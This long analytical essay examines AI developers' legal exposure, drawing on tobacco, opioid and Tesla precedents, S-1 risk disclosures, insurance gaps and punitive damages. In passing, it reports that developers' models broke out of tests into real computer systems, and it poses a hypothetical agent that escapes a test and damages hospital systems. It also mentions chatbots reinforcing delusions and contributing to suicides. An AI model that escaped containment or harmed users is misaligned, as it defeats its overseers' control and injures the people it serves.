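Meta could also argue that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits the penalty. The *State Farm* limits on punitive damages are less useful to it here, because judges tend to give more weight to an amount a legislature has set.

The number of violations may matter more than either constitutional argument. If an appeals court allowed one violation per resident and kept the $570 rate, Meta would owe about $1.2 billion. State courts have cut large penalties before. In 2015, South Carolina's supreme court more than halved a $327 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of an antipsychotic drug.

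*Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) reaches its total by adding this judgment to the August settlement. That total is premature because the judgment, which is the larger part, could shrink by billions on appeal. But even a 90% cut would leave $2.5 billion for one small state. At that reduced rate per person, the whole country would be owed about $400 billion.

### AI developers and cigarette makers compared

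Olson thinks AI developers could follow the same path as Meta, with legal exposure that builds slowly and then "become[s] enormous". The Federation of American Scientists' *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (2026) argues that harms such as psychosis linked to chatbots look more like a public health crisis than a series of separate injuries. King expects the cases to move faster this time and says AI developers won't have "5-7 years" to work out how to protect children. The states settled with Meta less than three years after suing it, while 44 years passed between the first smoker's suit and the 1998 settlement.

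The table covers seven features that affected what cigarette makers paid. The middle column gives the likely effect of each on AI developers' liability, compared with tobacco.

| Feature | Effect on expected liability | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of harm across a population | Much lower for injury claims, little change for deception claims | Strong |
| Dependence on the product | Lower | Weak |
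| Concealment of danger | Lower for catastrophes, unclear for harm to users | Moderate |
| Benefits to users | Lower for whole models, little change for single features | Moderate |
| Number of sellers | Slightly lower | Weak |
| Passing costs to customers | Lower | Moderate |
| Public money to recover | Lower | Moderate |

**Proof of harm.** Smokers are roughly 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, so about 19 of every 20 smokers with the disease wouldn't have it if they hadn't smoked. A state could therefore use statistics to estimate how much smoking had cost it. If chatbots raised their users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 1,000 more of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide each year. Those deaths would be only about 1 in 100 suicides among users, too few to show up in national statistics. Chatbots may also prevent some suicides, so it's uncertain whether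 they raise or lower the total.

Families can still use chat logs to prove causation in a single case. The Los Angeles verdict also suggests that a jury may accept an addiction claim while scientists are still arguing about the general effect. The lack of population-level evidence mainly makes it harder to build thousands of strong cases instead of a few.

Nicotine addiction weakened the argument that smokers chose to smoke, and it kept them buying when prices rose. The evidence that chatbots cause dependence is thin. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with about 1,000 people and found that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But the participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. A developer that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, but one that charges a flat monthly fee loses money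 on its heaviest users. Dependence should matter least for a developer that sells mainly to businesses, as Anthropic does.

**Concealment.** Cigarette makers denied for decades that smoking was dangerous. AI executives talk publicly about catastrophe, so a plaintiff would struggle to prove they hid that risk. They have said much less about chatbots that reinforce delusions, and the states suing OpenAI allege that it marketed ChatGPT as safe when it knew otherwise. Internal files will probably decide whether AI companies hid what they knew, and outsiders have seen few of them. Meta's internal files were damaging. Galloway quotes an employee who wrote that "targeting 11-year-olds feels like tobacco companies a couple decades ago".

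In states that weigh a design's risks against its benefits, a developer can point to its model's benefits to medicine, science and ordinary work, whereas cigarette makers had little to offer except pleasure. This defence is good against a claim that nobody should sell the model at all, but poor against a claim over a missing age check, because the developer could add the check and keep nearly all the benefits. Cigarette makers could also argue that no truly safe cigarette existed, while an AI developer can change its product in weeks. The developer can therefore reduce future claims more easily than cigarette makers could, but a plaintiff can also more easily show that it should have acted sooner.

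Four companies sold nearly all American cigarettes in 1998, so the states could settle with nearly the whole industry at once. A few companies also dominate consumer chatbots in the United States, but anyone can download an open model and run it without further contact with its developer. Conspiracy claims also look weaker against AI developers, who often criticise one another in public, than against cigarette makers, who coordinated their denials.

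**Passing on costs.** Cigarette makers could raise prices together because their competitors faced similar costs. Cheap open models make this much harder. Imagine a developer with 100 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month and cost $12 to serve. It makes $800 million a month, and then agrees to pay the states $1 a month per subscriber:

| Response | Subscribers | Monthly profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
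| Raises the price to $21 and loses 3% of subscribers | 97 million | $776 million |
| Raises the price to $21 and loses 15% | 85 million | $680 million |
| Keeps the price at $20 | 100 million | $700 million |

If few customers would leave over a price increase, the developer can pass most of the payment on to them. But if 15% would switch to a cheaper model, the developer does better to keep its price and pay the whole amount itself. Shareholders would then resist a settlement harder than Philip Morris's did, and the states could expect less money. The ability to pass on the payment affects settlements more than verdicts, because a court award doesn't shrink when the company has to bear it alone.

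Meta's settlement is meant to solve this problem by tying part of the money and the stricter limits to what competitors do. It has already had some effect, as TikTok agreed in September to time limits for teenagers in Alabama, according to Shahid. AI developers would find such a deal harder to arrange, because the developer of a free model may earn nothing from it and may be in a country where American states have little power.

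When the states settled with the tobacco companies in 1998, they could point to decades of medical bills for smokers. A state could say that chatbots have cost it money for crisis care, police work or repairs to hacked computers, but nobody appears to have published a reliable total. DeKalb County's claim against Meta is an example of how a public body might try to calculate one. The states suing OpenAI don't need such a figure to win penalties for deception.

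Given these features, injury claims should cost AI developers less than they cost cigarette makers for a similar number of users. The main exception is suits by states over misleading statements. These suits avoid the problems of proving causation and lost public money, and a product with hundreds of millions of users can lead to a very large number of violations.

### Asbestos, opioids and firearms

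Of the rival precedents from other industries, asbestos is the best for a harm too large for the companies to pay for. Makers of this insulating material knew for decades that its dust was dangerous, and the resulting diseases often took more than 20 years to appear. The research organisation RAND estimated in 2005 that about 730,000 people had made claims by the end of 2002, at a cost of about $70 billion to companies and insurers. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and dozens of others followed. The trust that took over Johns-Manville's debts has recently paid about 5% of each claim's assessed value.

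As the main asbestos producers went bankrupt, lawyers sued companies with a weaker connection to asbestos, including businesses that had only used it in their products. If an AI developer ran out of money, people might likewise sue the companies that had built its model into their services.

The opioid litigation is probably a better precedent than tobacco for the states' suits. States, cities and counties sued opioid makers, distributors and pharmacies, and won settlements worth more than $50 billion. The largest, for $26 billion, came from three distributors and Johnson & Johnson in 2022. The companies mostly owe fixed amounts over a set period, as Meta does, and most of the money must go to treatment and prevention. The legal theories were less successful in court. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million public nuisance award against Johnson & Johnson, but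 companies still paid billions to avoid the risk of losing elsewhere.

Firearms makers fared much better. From 1998 more than 30 cities and counties sued them, partly in imitation of the tobacco cases. Congress responded in 2005 with a law that blocks most suits over crimes committed with guns. The law has exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Families of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting used that exception against Remington, whose insurers paid $73 million in 2022. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the law barred Mexico's suit against American gun makers.

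AI developers could seek similar protection. Such a federal law would reduce their expected liability more than any of the seven features in the comparison with tobacco, but they would first have to persuade Congress. The gun makers had the support of a large, well-organised group of voters, while most of the attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October belong to the president's party.

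## How warnings to investors can be used in court

A company selling shares has good reason to describe its risks in detail. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* notes that risk factors both warn investors and protect the company from later lawsuits. But an S-1 is public, so if a developer warns shareholders that its chatbot could contribute to suicides, a bereaved family can quote the warning to show that the company foresaw the danger.

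Los Angeles County has already used a warning in an S-1 as evidence in a suit against Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children. Los Angeles County Counsel's *Complaint for Public Nuisance, Violations of California False Advertising Law* quotes Roblox's safety chief as saying that any incident that puts a child at risk is "one too many". It contrasts this with the company's S-1, which admitted that Roblox was "unable to prevent all such [inappropriate] interactions". A company can sincerely regret every incident and still fail to prevent them all, so the two statements need not be the calculated contradiction the county alleges. They were also made four years apart, not simultaneously as the county says. The S-1 is better evidence that Roblox knew by November 2020 that its safeguards were missing some incidents.

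### How a warning becomes evidence

Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts. The rule doesn't cover a company's own statements when its opponent offers them, so a plaintiff can quote the company's S-1 against it. The company generally can't quote the same S-1 to prove that its product was safe.

A plaintiff suing for negligence must show that the company should have foreseen the general kind of harm that occurred. In a California failure-to-warn case, knowledge of the risk is part of the claim, so the company can argue that nobody could have known of the danger at the time, according to Sheppard Mullin's *California Supreme Court Holds That a Defendant May Present State-of-the-Art Evidence*. A developer that had already warned investors about the same danger could hardly make that argument.

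To be useful in court, a warning has to describe the kind of injury the plaintiff suffered. Anthropic's warning about existential risks would be of little help to a family whose relative died after Claude recommended the wrong dose of a medicine, and a judge might exclude it as more likely to alarm the jury than to inform it. SpaceX's warning about exploitative images from Grok's "Spicy" mode would be much more useful to someone whose photograph a stranger had altered using that mode.

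A warning's value as evidence also depends on its date. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX on November 23, 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok. Oregon cites an estimate that people created about 3 million of these images in 11 days around the new year. SpaceX didn't publish its S-1 until May, so the risk factor is weak evidence of what the company knew in January, but it would be much stronger evidence in a case over an image from June.

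*Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Oregon cited SpaceX's filings for the number of users. As evidence about Grok's safeguards, the state instead points to reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to a national clearinghouse, which rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. Federal law requires companies to report such material when they learn of it, so the rise could partly reflect better detection, but the state can still use the figures against the company that supplied them.

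SpaceX answered that the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms and worked around its safeguards. But Justia's *Failures to Warn Supporting Products Liability Legal Claims* explains that a company can be liable for failing to warn about predictable misuse. SpaceX would find it hard to call such misuse unpredictable after describing the risk to investors.

A developer can reply that a risk factor only lists possibilities. Satter, Wang and Dastin noted in their Reuters report on SpaceX's filing that the company didn't necessarily expect every outcome it listed. This argument, which resembles the Sixth Circuit's reasoning in the Yum! Brands case, works well for a generic warning but poorly for one that describes past events, and suits like those against Alphabet and Facebook push companies to describe such events. According to Mondaq's *Potential Liability for Failure to Update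 Hypothetical Risk Factor Disclosure*, the Second Circuit let investors bring a similar suit against the exercise-bike maker Peloton for describing excess inventory as only a possibility after it had already cut prices to clear it.

Punitive damages require more than foreseeability. In California, the plaintiff must show by clear and convincing evidence that the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The plaintiff must also trace that disregard to an officer, director or managing agent, so a company may avoid punitive damages if only junior staff knew of the danger. An S-1 makes that defence harder because the chief executive and most of the directors sign it. But a developer that described a danger and then spent heavily to reduce it can argue that it didn't disregard anyone's safety.

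### Why users need their own warning

A warning to investors doesn't count as a warning to users. The duty to warn exists so that people can protect themselves, and a teenager using a chatbot won't read the company's prospectus. Before its 2019 IPO, Uber told investors about numerous allegations of sexual assault by its drivers. That April, CNN (2019) reported that three people had sued Uber over attacks by men posing as its drivers. The plaintiffs argued that Uber knew of five similar alleged assaults in the area but had never warned local users.

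Companies may worry that a warning to users will also count against them. The trade magazine In Compliance calls it a "difficult issue" whether a warning label is an admission that the product is hazardous. Judges have good reason to be cautious about treating it as one, since sellers have a legal duty to give such warnings. A label may also give the company a defence against claims by someone who read it.

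### What happens when a company improves its product

In federal court, a plaintiff can't use a safety improvement made after the injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to keep companies from delaying improvements for fear of seeming to admit fault. A plaintiff can still use the improvement for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the company denies this.

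California's rule against using later safety measures as evidence is narrower than the federal rule. It covers negligence and other culpable conduct, but the state's supreme court ruled in 1974 that it doesn't apply to strict product liability. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam Raine's death. His parents might therefore be able to tell a San Francisco jury about the controls to support their strict-liability design-defect claim, but not to prove negligence.

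The rule protects changes that would have made the injury less likely. A new risk factor in a prospectus doesn't qualify, because it doesn't make users safer. Many federal courts also allow evidence of a company's investigation after an accident, as distinct from the repairs that followed. If a developer publishes a frank account of why its model failed and also fixes the model, a jury may hear about the account but not the fix.

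### The Coxon resignation

Shareholders can also compare a prospectus with safety reports, executives' essays or employees' posts to argue that the prospectus understated the danger.

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the company. He wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as agreeing with Coxon and adding that Anthropic was doing its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

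Seven weeks before Anthropic's S-1, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued that the company had two bad options. If it described the risks of AI in its staff's language, plaintiffs would have an admission in a filing that its main product might be catastrophic. If it used milder language, one of its senior researchers would be on record contradicting it. The article predicted that Anthropic would write about regulation, reputation and liability instead. But the S-1 explicitly named existential risk and acknowledged the concern among Anthropic's own people.

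That acknowledgement would make it hard for shareholders to claim that Anthropic hid the disagreement. Coxon's announcement had also drawn more than 115 million views, so the company could argue that his warning was already part of the "total mix" of information. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which gives Anthropic some help, but that he feared the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

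Coxon would be a more credible witness because he gave up money to speak, leaving Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. His weaknesses as a witness would be that he had worked there for only four months and still has equity in OpenAI, a direct competitor.

Hubinger's post may be more useful to a plaintiff. In federal court, an employee's statement about their own job counts as the company's statement if they made it while employed, and Hubinger was writing about the work he leads. California generally requires that the employee had authority to speak for the company, so a state judge might exclude the post. It is also less useful in injury cases because Hubinger considered the risk from current models low.

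Concerns that employees raised only internally could be more damaging. Days before SpaceX's IPO, the engineer Devin Kim sued xAI, alleging that it fired him for repeatedly raising safety concerns about Grok (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). He had worried that Grok might encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). These are only allegations, but if company records support them, investors could argue that they could not have known about the warnings when they bought shares.

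Disclosure doesn't always prevent a shareholder suit. According to Goodwin, investors sued Uber over a "deteriorating passenger safety record" even though its filing had mentioned assaults. Uber later settled for $200 million.

### Two readings of an open warning

Cigarette makers publicly denied what their own files showed. A guide in Trial (2025), a magazine for plaintiffs' lawyers, advises them to look for this kind of evidence of what the defendant "knew but failed to disclose". AI developers have published many of their own worries, and lawyers for plaintiffs and defendants will interpret this differently.

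The developer will argue that it can't have concealed a danger that its chief executive discussed in public. The plaintiff will argue that the developer knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) imagine a lawyer telling a jury that AI companies called their product dangerous, "then they unleashed it and sold it to your kid". Oregon's attorney general has already come close to this argument by accusing SpaceX of having "knowingly designed" a product without obviously necessary safeguards (quoted in Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*).

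Tesla's cases test both arguments, because the carmaker sells a feature called Autopilot and tells drivers to keep paying attention. Jeremy Banner died in 2019 when his Tesla drove under a truck about ten seconds after he switched on Autopilot. The owner's manual warned that the system might not detect every object, and an on-screen message was set to remind him to keep his hands on the wheel. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz, 2025), a Florida appeals court ruled that Banner's estate couldn't seek punitive damages. Florida requires recklessness comparable to manslaughter for such damages, and the court found that the evidence fell short, citing Tesla's repeated warnings and its compliance with industry standards.

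Tesla's warnings also helped it defeat a shareholder suit over Musk's safety claims. The Ninth Circuit rejected the suit in December 2025, partly because the company had said the system needed a "fully attentive driver" (Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025)).

The warnings helped Tesla much less in a case over another 2019 crash in Florida, which killed a young woman standing beside a parked car and badly injured her boyfriend. A federal jury ordered Tesla to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026). Tesla had argued throughout that Autopilot was never a substitute for the driver's attention, but Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, notes that Tesla's own descriptions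 of the feature contained "bold claims".

The two Florida results are hard to reconcile. One difference is that the couple had never seen Tesla's warnings, but that doesn't fully explain the punitive award, which is supposed to depend on the company's conduct. In California, a judge has also let a jury decide whether a Tesla driver relied on overstated claims by the company and Musk before a crash that killed a 15-year-old boy (Singleton's *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*).

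Even a clear warning to the injured person may not protect a manufacturer from liability. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a man who mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, despite a prominent warning that pictured someone being thrown into the air. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. He argued that other manufacturers used a safer design, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the jury's decision in his favour.

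These rulings suggest that a warning helps a company most when the injured person received it and the company's advertising didn't contradict it. Essays and risk factors rarely reach the injured person. They help rebut a claim that a developer hid the risk of catastrophe, but they won't excuse a missing age check. A plaintiff who argues that a company knew of a danger and "sold it anyway" also needs to show that it ignored a reasonable precaution, since every carmaker knows that some of its customers will die in crashes.

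Publishing only some safety data can hurt a company in court. Uber defends its record by citing the safety data it publishes and a 44% fall in serious sexual assault reports since 2017. Straight Arrow News' *Court filings cite 400K sexual misconduct reports; Uber defends safety record* reports that court filings cite about 400,000 sexual misconduct reports, most of which Uber says it hasn't audited. A jury may conclude that Uber was careful or that it published only its better numbers.

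### Whether companies will say less

VandeHei and Allen wrote in October that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", and expected companies' lawyers to tone it down. Stock-market filings show little evidence of this so far. Anthropic published its warning about human extinction three and a half weeks later. That summer, while preparing their IPOs, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. Eight states then used OpenAI's admissions against it in court, which gives other companies a reason to disclose less.

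Anthropic's lack of immediate comment on Coxon's resignation is weak evidence that the company has become more cautious about injury suits. Securities law restricts what a company can say before an IPO, so Anthropic's lawyers would have advised restraint anyway.

The pressure to disclose less will probably be greater for voluntary safety reports than for prospectuses. In an invented example, a detailed risk factor cuts the chance of a $22.5 billion shareholder loss from 2% to 1%, which is worth $225 million. It also raises the plaintiffs' chance of winning by 5 percentage points in each of 1,000 injury suits worth $1 million, which costs $50 million. The company is better off publishing the risk factor. A research post on its website could carry the same $50 million cost but give much less protection against shareholder suits. A developer might therefore keep 94 pages of risk factors and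 stop publishing its failed tests.

It might also route sensitive research through its lawyers and claim that the results are confidential, as cigarette makers did until the Minnesota case.

### Protecting safety disclosures

One remedy is to make disclosure compulsory. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but a plaintiff can still seek the same facts in a lawsuit. The law does little to make developers disclose research on delusions or suicide, because those harms may never meet its definition of a catastrophe.

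Another option is to protect developers from some lawsuits in return for openness, as Senator Lummis's RISE Act would. This could encourage disclosure, but some injured people would lose their claims against the developer.

Congress has also limited how plaintiffs can use a disclosure as evidence while leaving their claims intact. In 1998, to encourage companies to share what they knew about the Year 2000 computer bug, it passed a law that generally stopped plaintiffs from using those statements as proof that their contents were true, with exceptions for cases such as fraud. Federal law similarly keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, although the investigators' factual findings can often be used.

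A similar law for AI could protect only the safety reports that a developer publishes, and leave its internal emails and test results available to plaintiffs. If a report revealed that a chatbot mishandled 3% of test conversations about suicide, a family suing the developer couldn't quote the report in court but could still demand the test data and question the engineers. The developer would gain only modest protection, since the family would know from the report what to ask for. Protecting the test data as well would encourage more openness, but it could leave the family unable to prove what the developer knew.

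## How large the exposure could be and who would pay

There is too little data to forecast what lawsuits will cost AI developers, so the estimates here are illustrations based on stated assumptions. They suggest that a company as rich as Anthropic could pay for thousands of individual injuries or a settlement with the states, but not for the worst disasters it warns about. Insurance would cover little of a loss that large, and victims and taxpayers would bear most of it.

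### Many individual injuries

The expected cost of injury suits is the number of claims times the chance that each succeeds times the average award, plus the cost of defending them all. Every input in this table is an assumption:

| | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | 500 | 20,000 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 40% |
| Average award | $2 million | $5 million |
| Expected awards | $100 million | $40 billion |
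| Defence cost per claim | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Total defence cost | $250 million | $4 billion |
| Total | $350 million | $44 billion |

The high case is based on verdicts in other industries. Outside the special Florida litigation, smokers have won about 39% of their trials against Philip Morris since 1999, and a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google in March. Its weakest assumption is the number of claims, 20,000. OpenAI estimated that more than a million ChatGPT users a week showed signs of possible suicidal planning, and 20,000 is less than 2% of them. But most of those people were probably not harmed by the chatbot, and few injured people sue.

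In the low case, the company spends more on lawyers than on awards. In the high case, it would almost certainly settle. Cigarette makers paid about $250,000 per case to settle some 400 Florida suits, and 3M paid an average of $24,000 per claim over its earplugs. Settling 20,000 claims would cost $5 billion at the cigarette rate and $480 million at the 3M rate. The $44 billion is therefore close to a worst case for this kind of claim, in which a company fights every claim and juries treat it about as badly as they treat cigarette makers.

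OpenAI is more exposed to these claims than Anthropic because it has far more consumers and already faces dozens of suits. It is also less able to pay. In the high case, OpenAI would pay about $45 billion over several years, roughly as much cash as it was on track to burn in 2026.

### A settlement with the states

Under the 1998 tobacco settlement, what a company owes depends on how much it sells, so a similar deal for AI could charge each developer a percentage of its revenue. Anthropic is the easiest example because its accounts are public, although the states' main suits are against OpenAI and SpaceX. Anthropic's amended filing reported third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, according to Rijo. Four quarters at that level would total $67.8 billion.

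Two existing settlements suggest a range for the percentage. Meta will pay the states under 1% of its 2025 revenue each year for ten years, while Altria pays about 15% of its revenue from cigarettes and cigars, with no end date.

| | Meta's rate | Altria's rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of revenue | 1% | 15% |
| Yearly payment | $0.7 billion | $10.2 billion |
| As a share of $131 billion in cash | 0.5% | 8% |
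| Duration | 10 years | No end date |
| Present value at 5% a year | $5 billion | $203 billion |

These figures assume that revenue stays flat and that the states can charge for worldwide sales. Tobacco payments depend only on American sales. Under the same rule, the amounts would halve if half of Anthropic's revenue came from abroad. Revenue growth would raise them. Williams (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending on computing. With revenue of $300 billion a year, Anthropic would pay $45 billion a year at Altria's rate.

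Anthropic could easily find $10.2 billion in cash, but its profits are a tighter limit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges. A payment at Altria's rate would have taken all of that margin. Cigarette makers solved this problem by raising prices, but AI prices are falling. According to Nolan, contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The states would have little reason to demand a payment that put the company out of business, so a rate nearer to Meta's seems more likely.

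### A catastrophe larger than the company

If a faulty AI agent damaged the systems of 2 million companies and cost each of them $500,000, the losses would total $1 trillion. These figures are invented, and nobody can say with any confidence how likely such an event is.

Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash before its IPO and roughly $249 billion after its November share sales. At the end of June, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves among non-bank companies, according to Williams. But the money would cover only a quarter of the loss. Some of it is also committed, because Anthropic must spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure within 12 months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

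If Anthropic went bankrupt, the victims would share its assets with other creditors. Lenders with collateral would be paid first. Anthropic has signed $895.4 billion of long-term commitments, and suppliers whose contracts it broke could claim for their losses alongside the victims. If $250 billion were left for victims owed $1 trillion and suppliers owed $250 billion, both groups would get 20 cents for each dollar owed.

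A court could also give the victims shares in the reorganised company, as has happened in asbestos bankruptcies. Their value would depend on whether customers still trusted the company's models. The victims' own insurers would pay some of the remaining losses, and Congress might help, though it would have no obligation to.

### What insurance covers

Companies buy several kinds of liability insurance, and each leaves gaps:

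| Policy | What it normally covers | Common gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General liability | Bodily injury and damage to physical property | Lost data, professional services, intended harm |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses when a product or service fails | Bodily injury |
| Directors and officers (D&O) | Claims against managers, and shareholder suits against the company | Bodily injury |

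A family's suit over a suicide would normally fall under the developer's general liability insurance, a customer's suit over a failed coding agent under its errors and omissions policy, and an investor's suit over a false S-1 under its directors and officers policy. Each policy has a maximum payout, and California bars insurance for punitive damages and for penalties that the state wins under its Unfair Competition Law. The developer would therefore have to pay many of the most damaging awards itself.

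Anthropic warned investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). In its S-1, which Nolan quotes, the company also said that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity to cover a catastrophe. It thought insurers might lack the expertise as well, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

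The warning about capacity is plausible. American property and casualty insurers together hold very roughly $1 trillion of capital beyond what they have set aside for known claims, so a $1 trillion AI disaster would use up all of it. They also need that capital for hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to pay claims. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a republished version of that story, reports that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than the low-case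 total for individual injuries.

OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own. It responded that it had insurance and was looking at other arrangements, but had no captive at the time. A captive can help a company save for claims and buy cover from larger insurers. Without that cover, the risk stays with the company, which could have to pay if one big claim emptied the captive.

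### Why insurers are pulling back

In November 2025 news broke that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. AIG said it had "no plans to implement them at this time", according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*. In January 2026 standard exclusions for generative AI became available for any insurer to add to a general liability policy. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report by The Information that, by April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it, so the figure doesn't show how many policies have one.

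These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they can move costs back to the developer. A hospital whose own policy excludes AI errors has good reason to ask the developer for an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses if the model causes harm. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed indemnities with no upper limit. A developer that grants enough of these in effect insures its customers.

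Insurers find AI hard to price because one fault can cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. If the claims are roughly independent, like house fires in different towns, the insurer will almost always pay between 70 and 130 claims a year, for about $100 million in total. If all 10,000 customers use the same model and a single fault would hit them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average cost is still $100 million, but the insurer now needs access to $10 billion to be sure it can pay the claims.

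Insurers also lack a useful claims history. Futurism quotes an executive at the insurer Mosaic calling AI "too much of a black box". Past claims would go out of date quickly if AI progress sped up, and Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

Semafor cites cyberattack insurance as a more hopeful precedent. Insurers lost heavily in the 2010s, then raised premiums, narrowed their cover and collected better data. Insurers may well adapt to ordinary AI errors in the same way, but this approach would help less with a catastrophe, because they can't build a long record of losses from an event that might happen only once.

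### The judgment-proof problem

A person or company is judgment-proof if it can't pay a court award in full. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this affects safety as well as compensation. Someone who can lose no more than their assets has no financial reason to care whether a harm is two or ten times that amount, so they spend too little on preventing it. They also have less reason to buy insurance, and they take part in dangerous activities too often.

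In an invented example, a developer's owners can lose at most $250 billion, counting the value of the business. A disaster would cost $1 trillion. Extra safety testing would cost $1 billion a year and cut the annual chance of disaster from 0.3% to 0.1%.

| | Without testing | With testing | Saved by testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm to everyone | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
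| Expected cost to the owners | $750 million | $250 million | $500 million |

The testing is worth doing because it prevents $2 billion of expected harm for $1 billion. But it saves the owners only $500 million, so they lose money by paying for it. The cost could also come from releasing a model later. Anthropic warned that delaying a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes.

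This calculation assumes strict liability, where the company pays even if it was careful. A negligence rule is slightly better at getting the owners to pay for testing. If the testing cost $600 million, they would refuse it under strict liability, because it would save them only $500 million. Under negligence, a company that tests properly owes nothing after a disaster, so the owners would pay for the testing because it would save them the full $750 million. But a court has to know which tests a careful developer would have run, and it may have no established standard to go by.

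The problem is more serious for some companies than for others. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion at its IPO, and a $1 trillion disaster could wipe out most of that even if nobody sued, so its owners have much more to lose than its cash. For Anthropic, the problem becomes severe only when the harm is larger than that. If a pandemic killed a million people, the loss would be $9.6 trillion at the $9.6 million per life that Engstrom and Rabin use for smoking, more than six times Anthropic's IPO valuation. The problem becomes severe at much smaller harms for a small developer with little money, and for anyone who releases a dangerous model for free.

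### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts can't make a defendant pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or ends the legal system. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts collect part of the expected cost earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases where similar conduct could have led to a catastrophe.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $5 million of damage to a hospital's computers. Suppose also that experts conclude that one in 10,000 such incidents would become a $1 trillion disaster, of which the developer could pay only $250 billion. The unpaid $750 billion, divided by 10,000, is $75 million. If courts added $75 million to the award in every such case, the developer would on average pay for the whole risk, and the safety testing in the previous example would be worth its cost to the owners.

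The idea directly addresses the judgment-proof problem, but courts would find it hard to apply. The one-in-10,000 figure would come from rival experts, and changing it to one in 1,000 would raise the award to $750 million. Even the $75 million award is 15 times the compensation, which would probably exceed the Supreme Court's *State Farm* limits on punitive damages. A plaintiff would have to argue that the award is for the risk the company took and not for injuries to people outside the case, which juries aren't allowed to punish. Courts haven't settled whether that argument would succeed.

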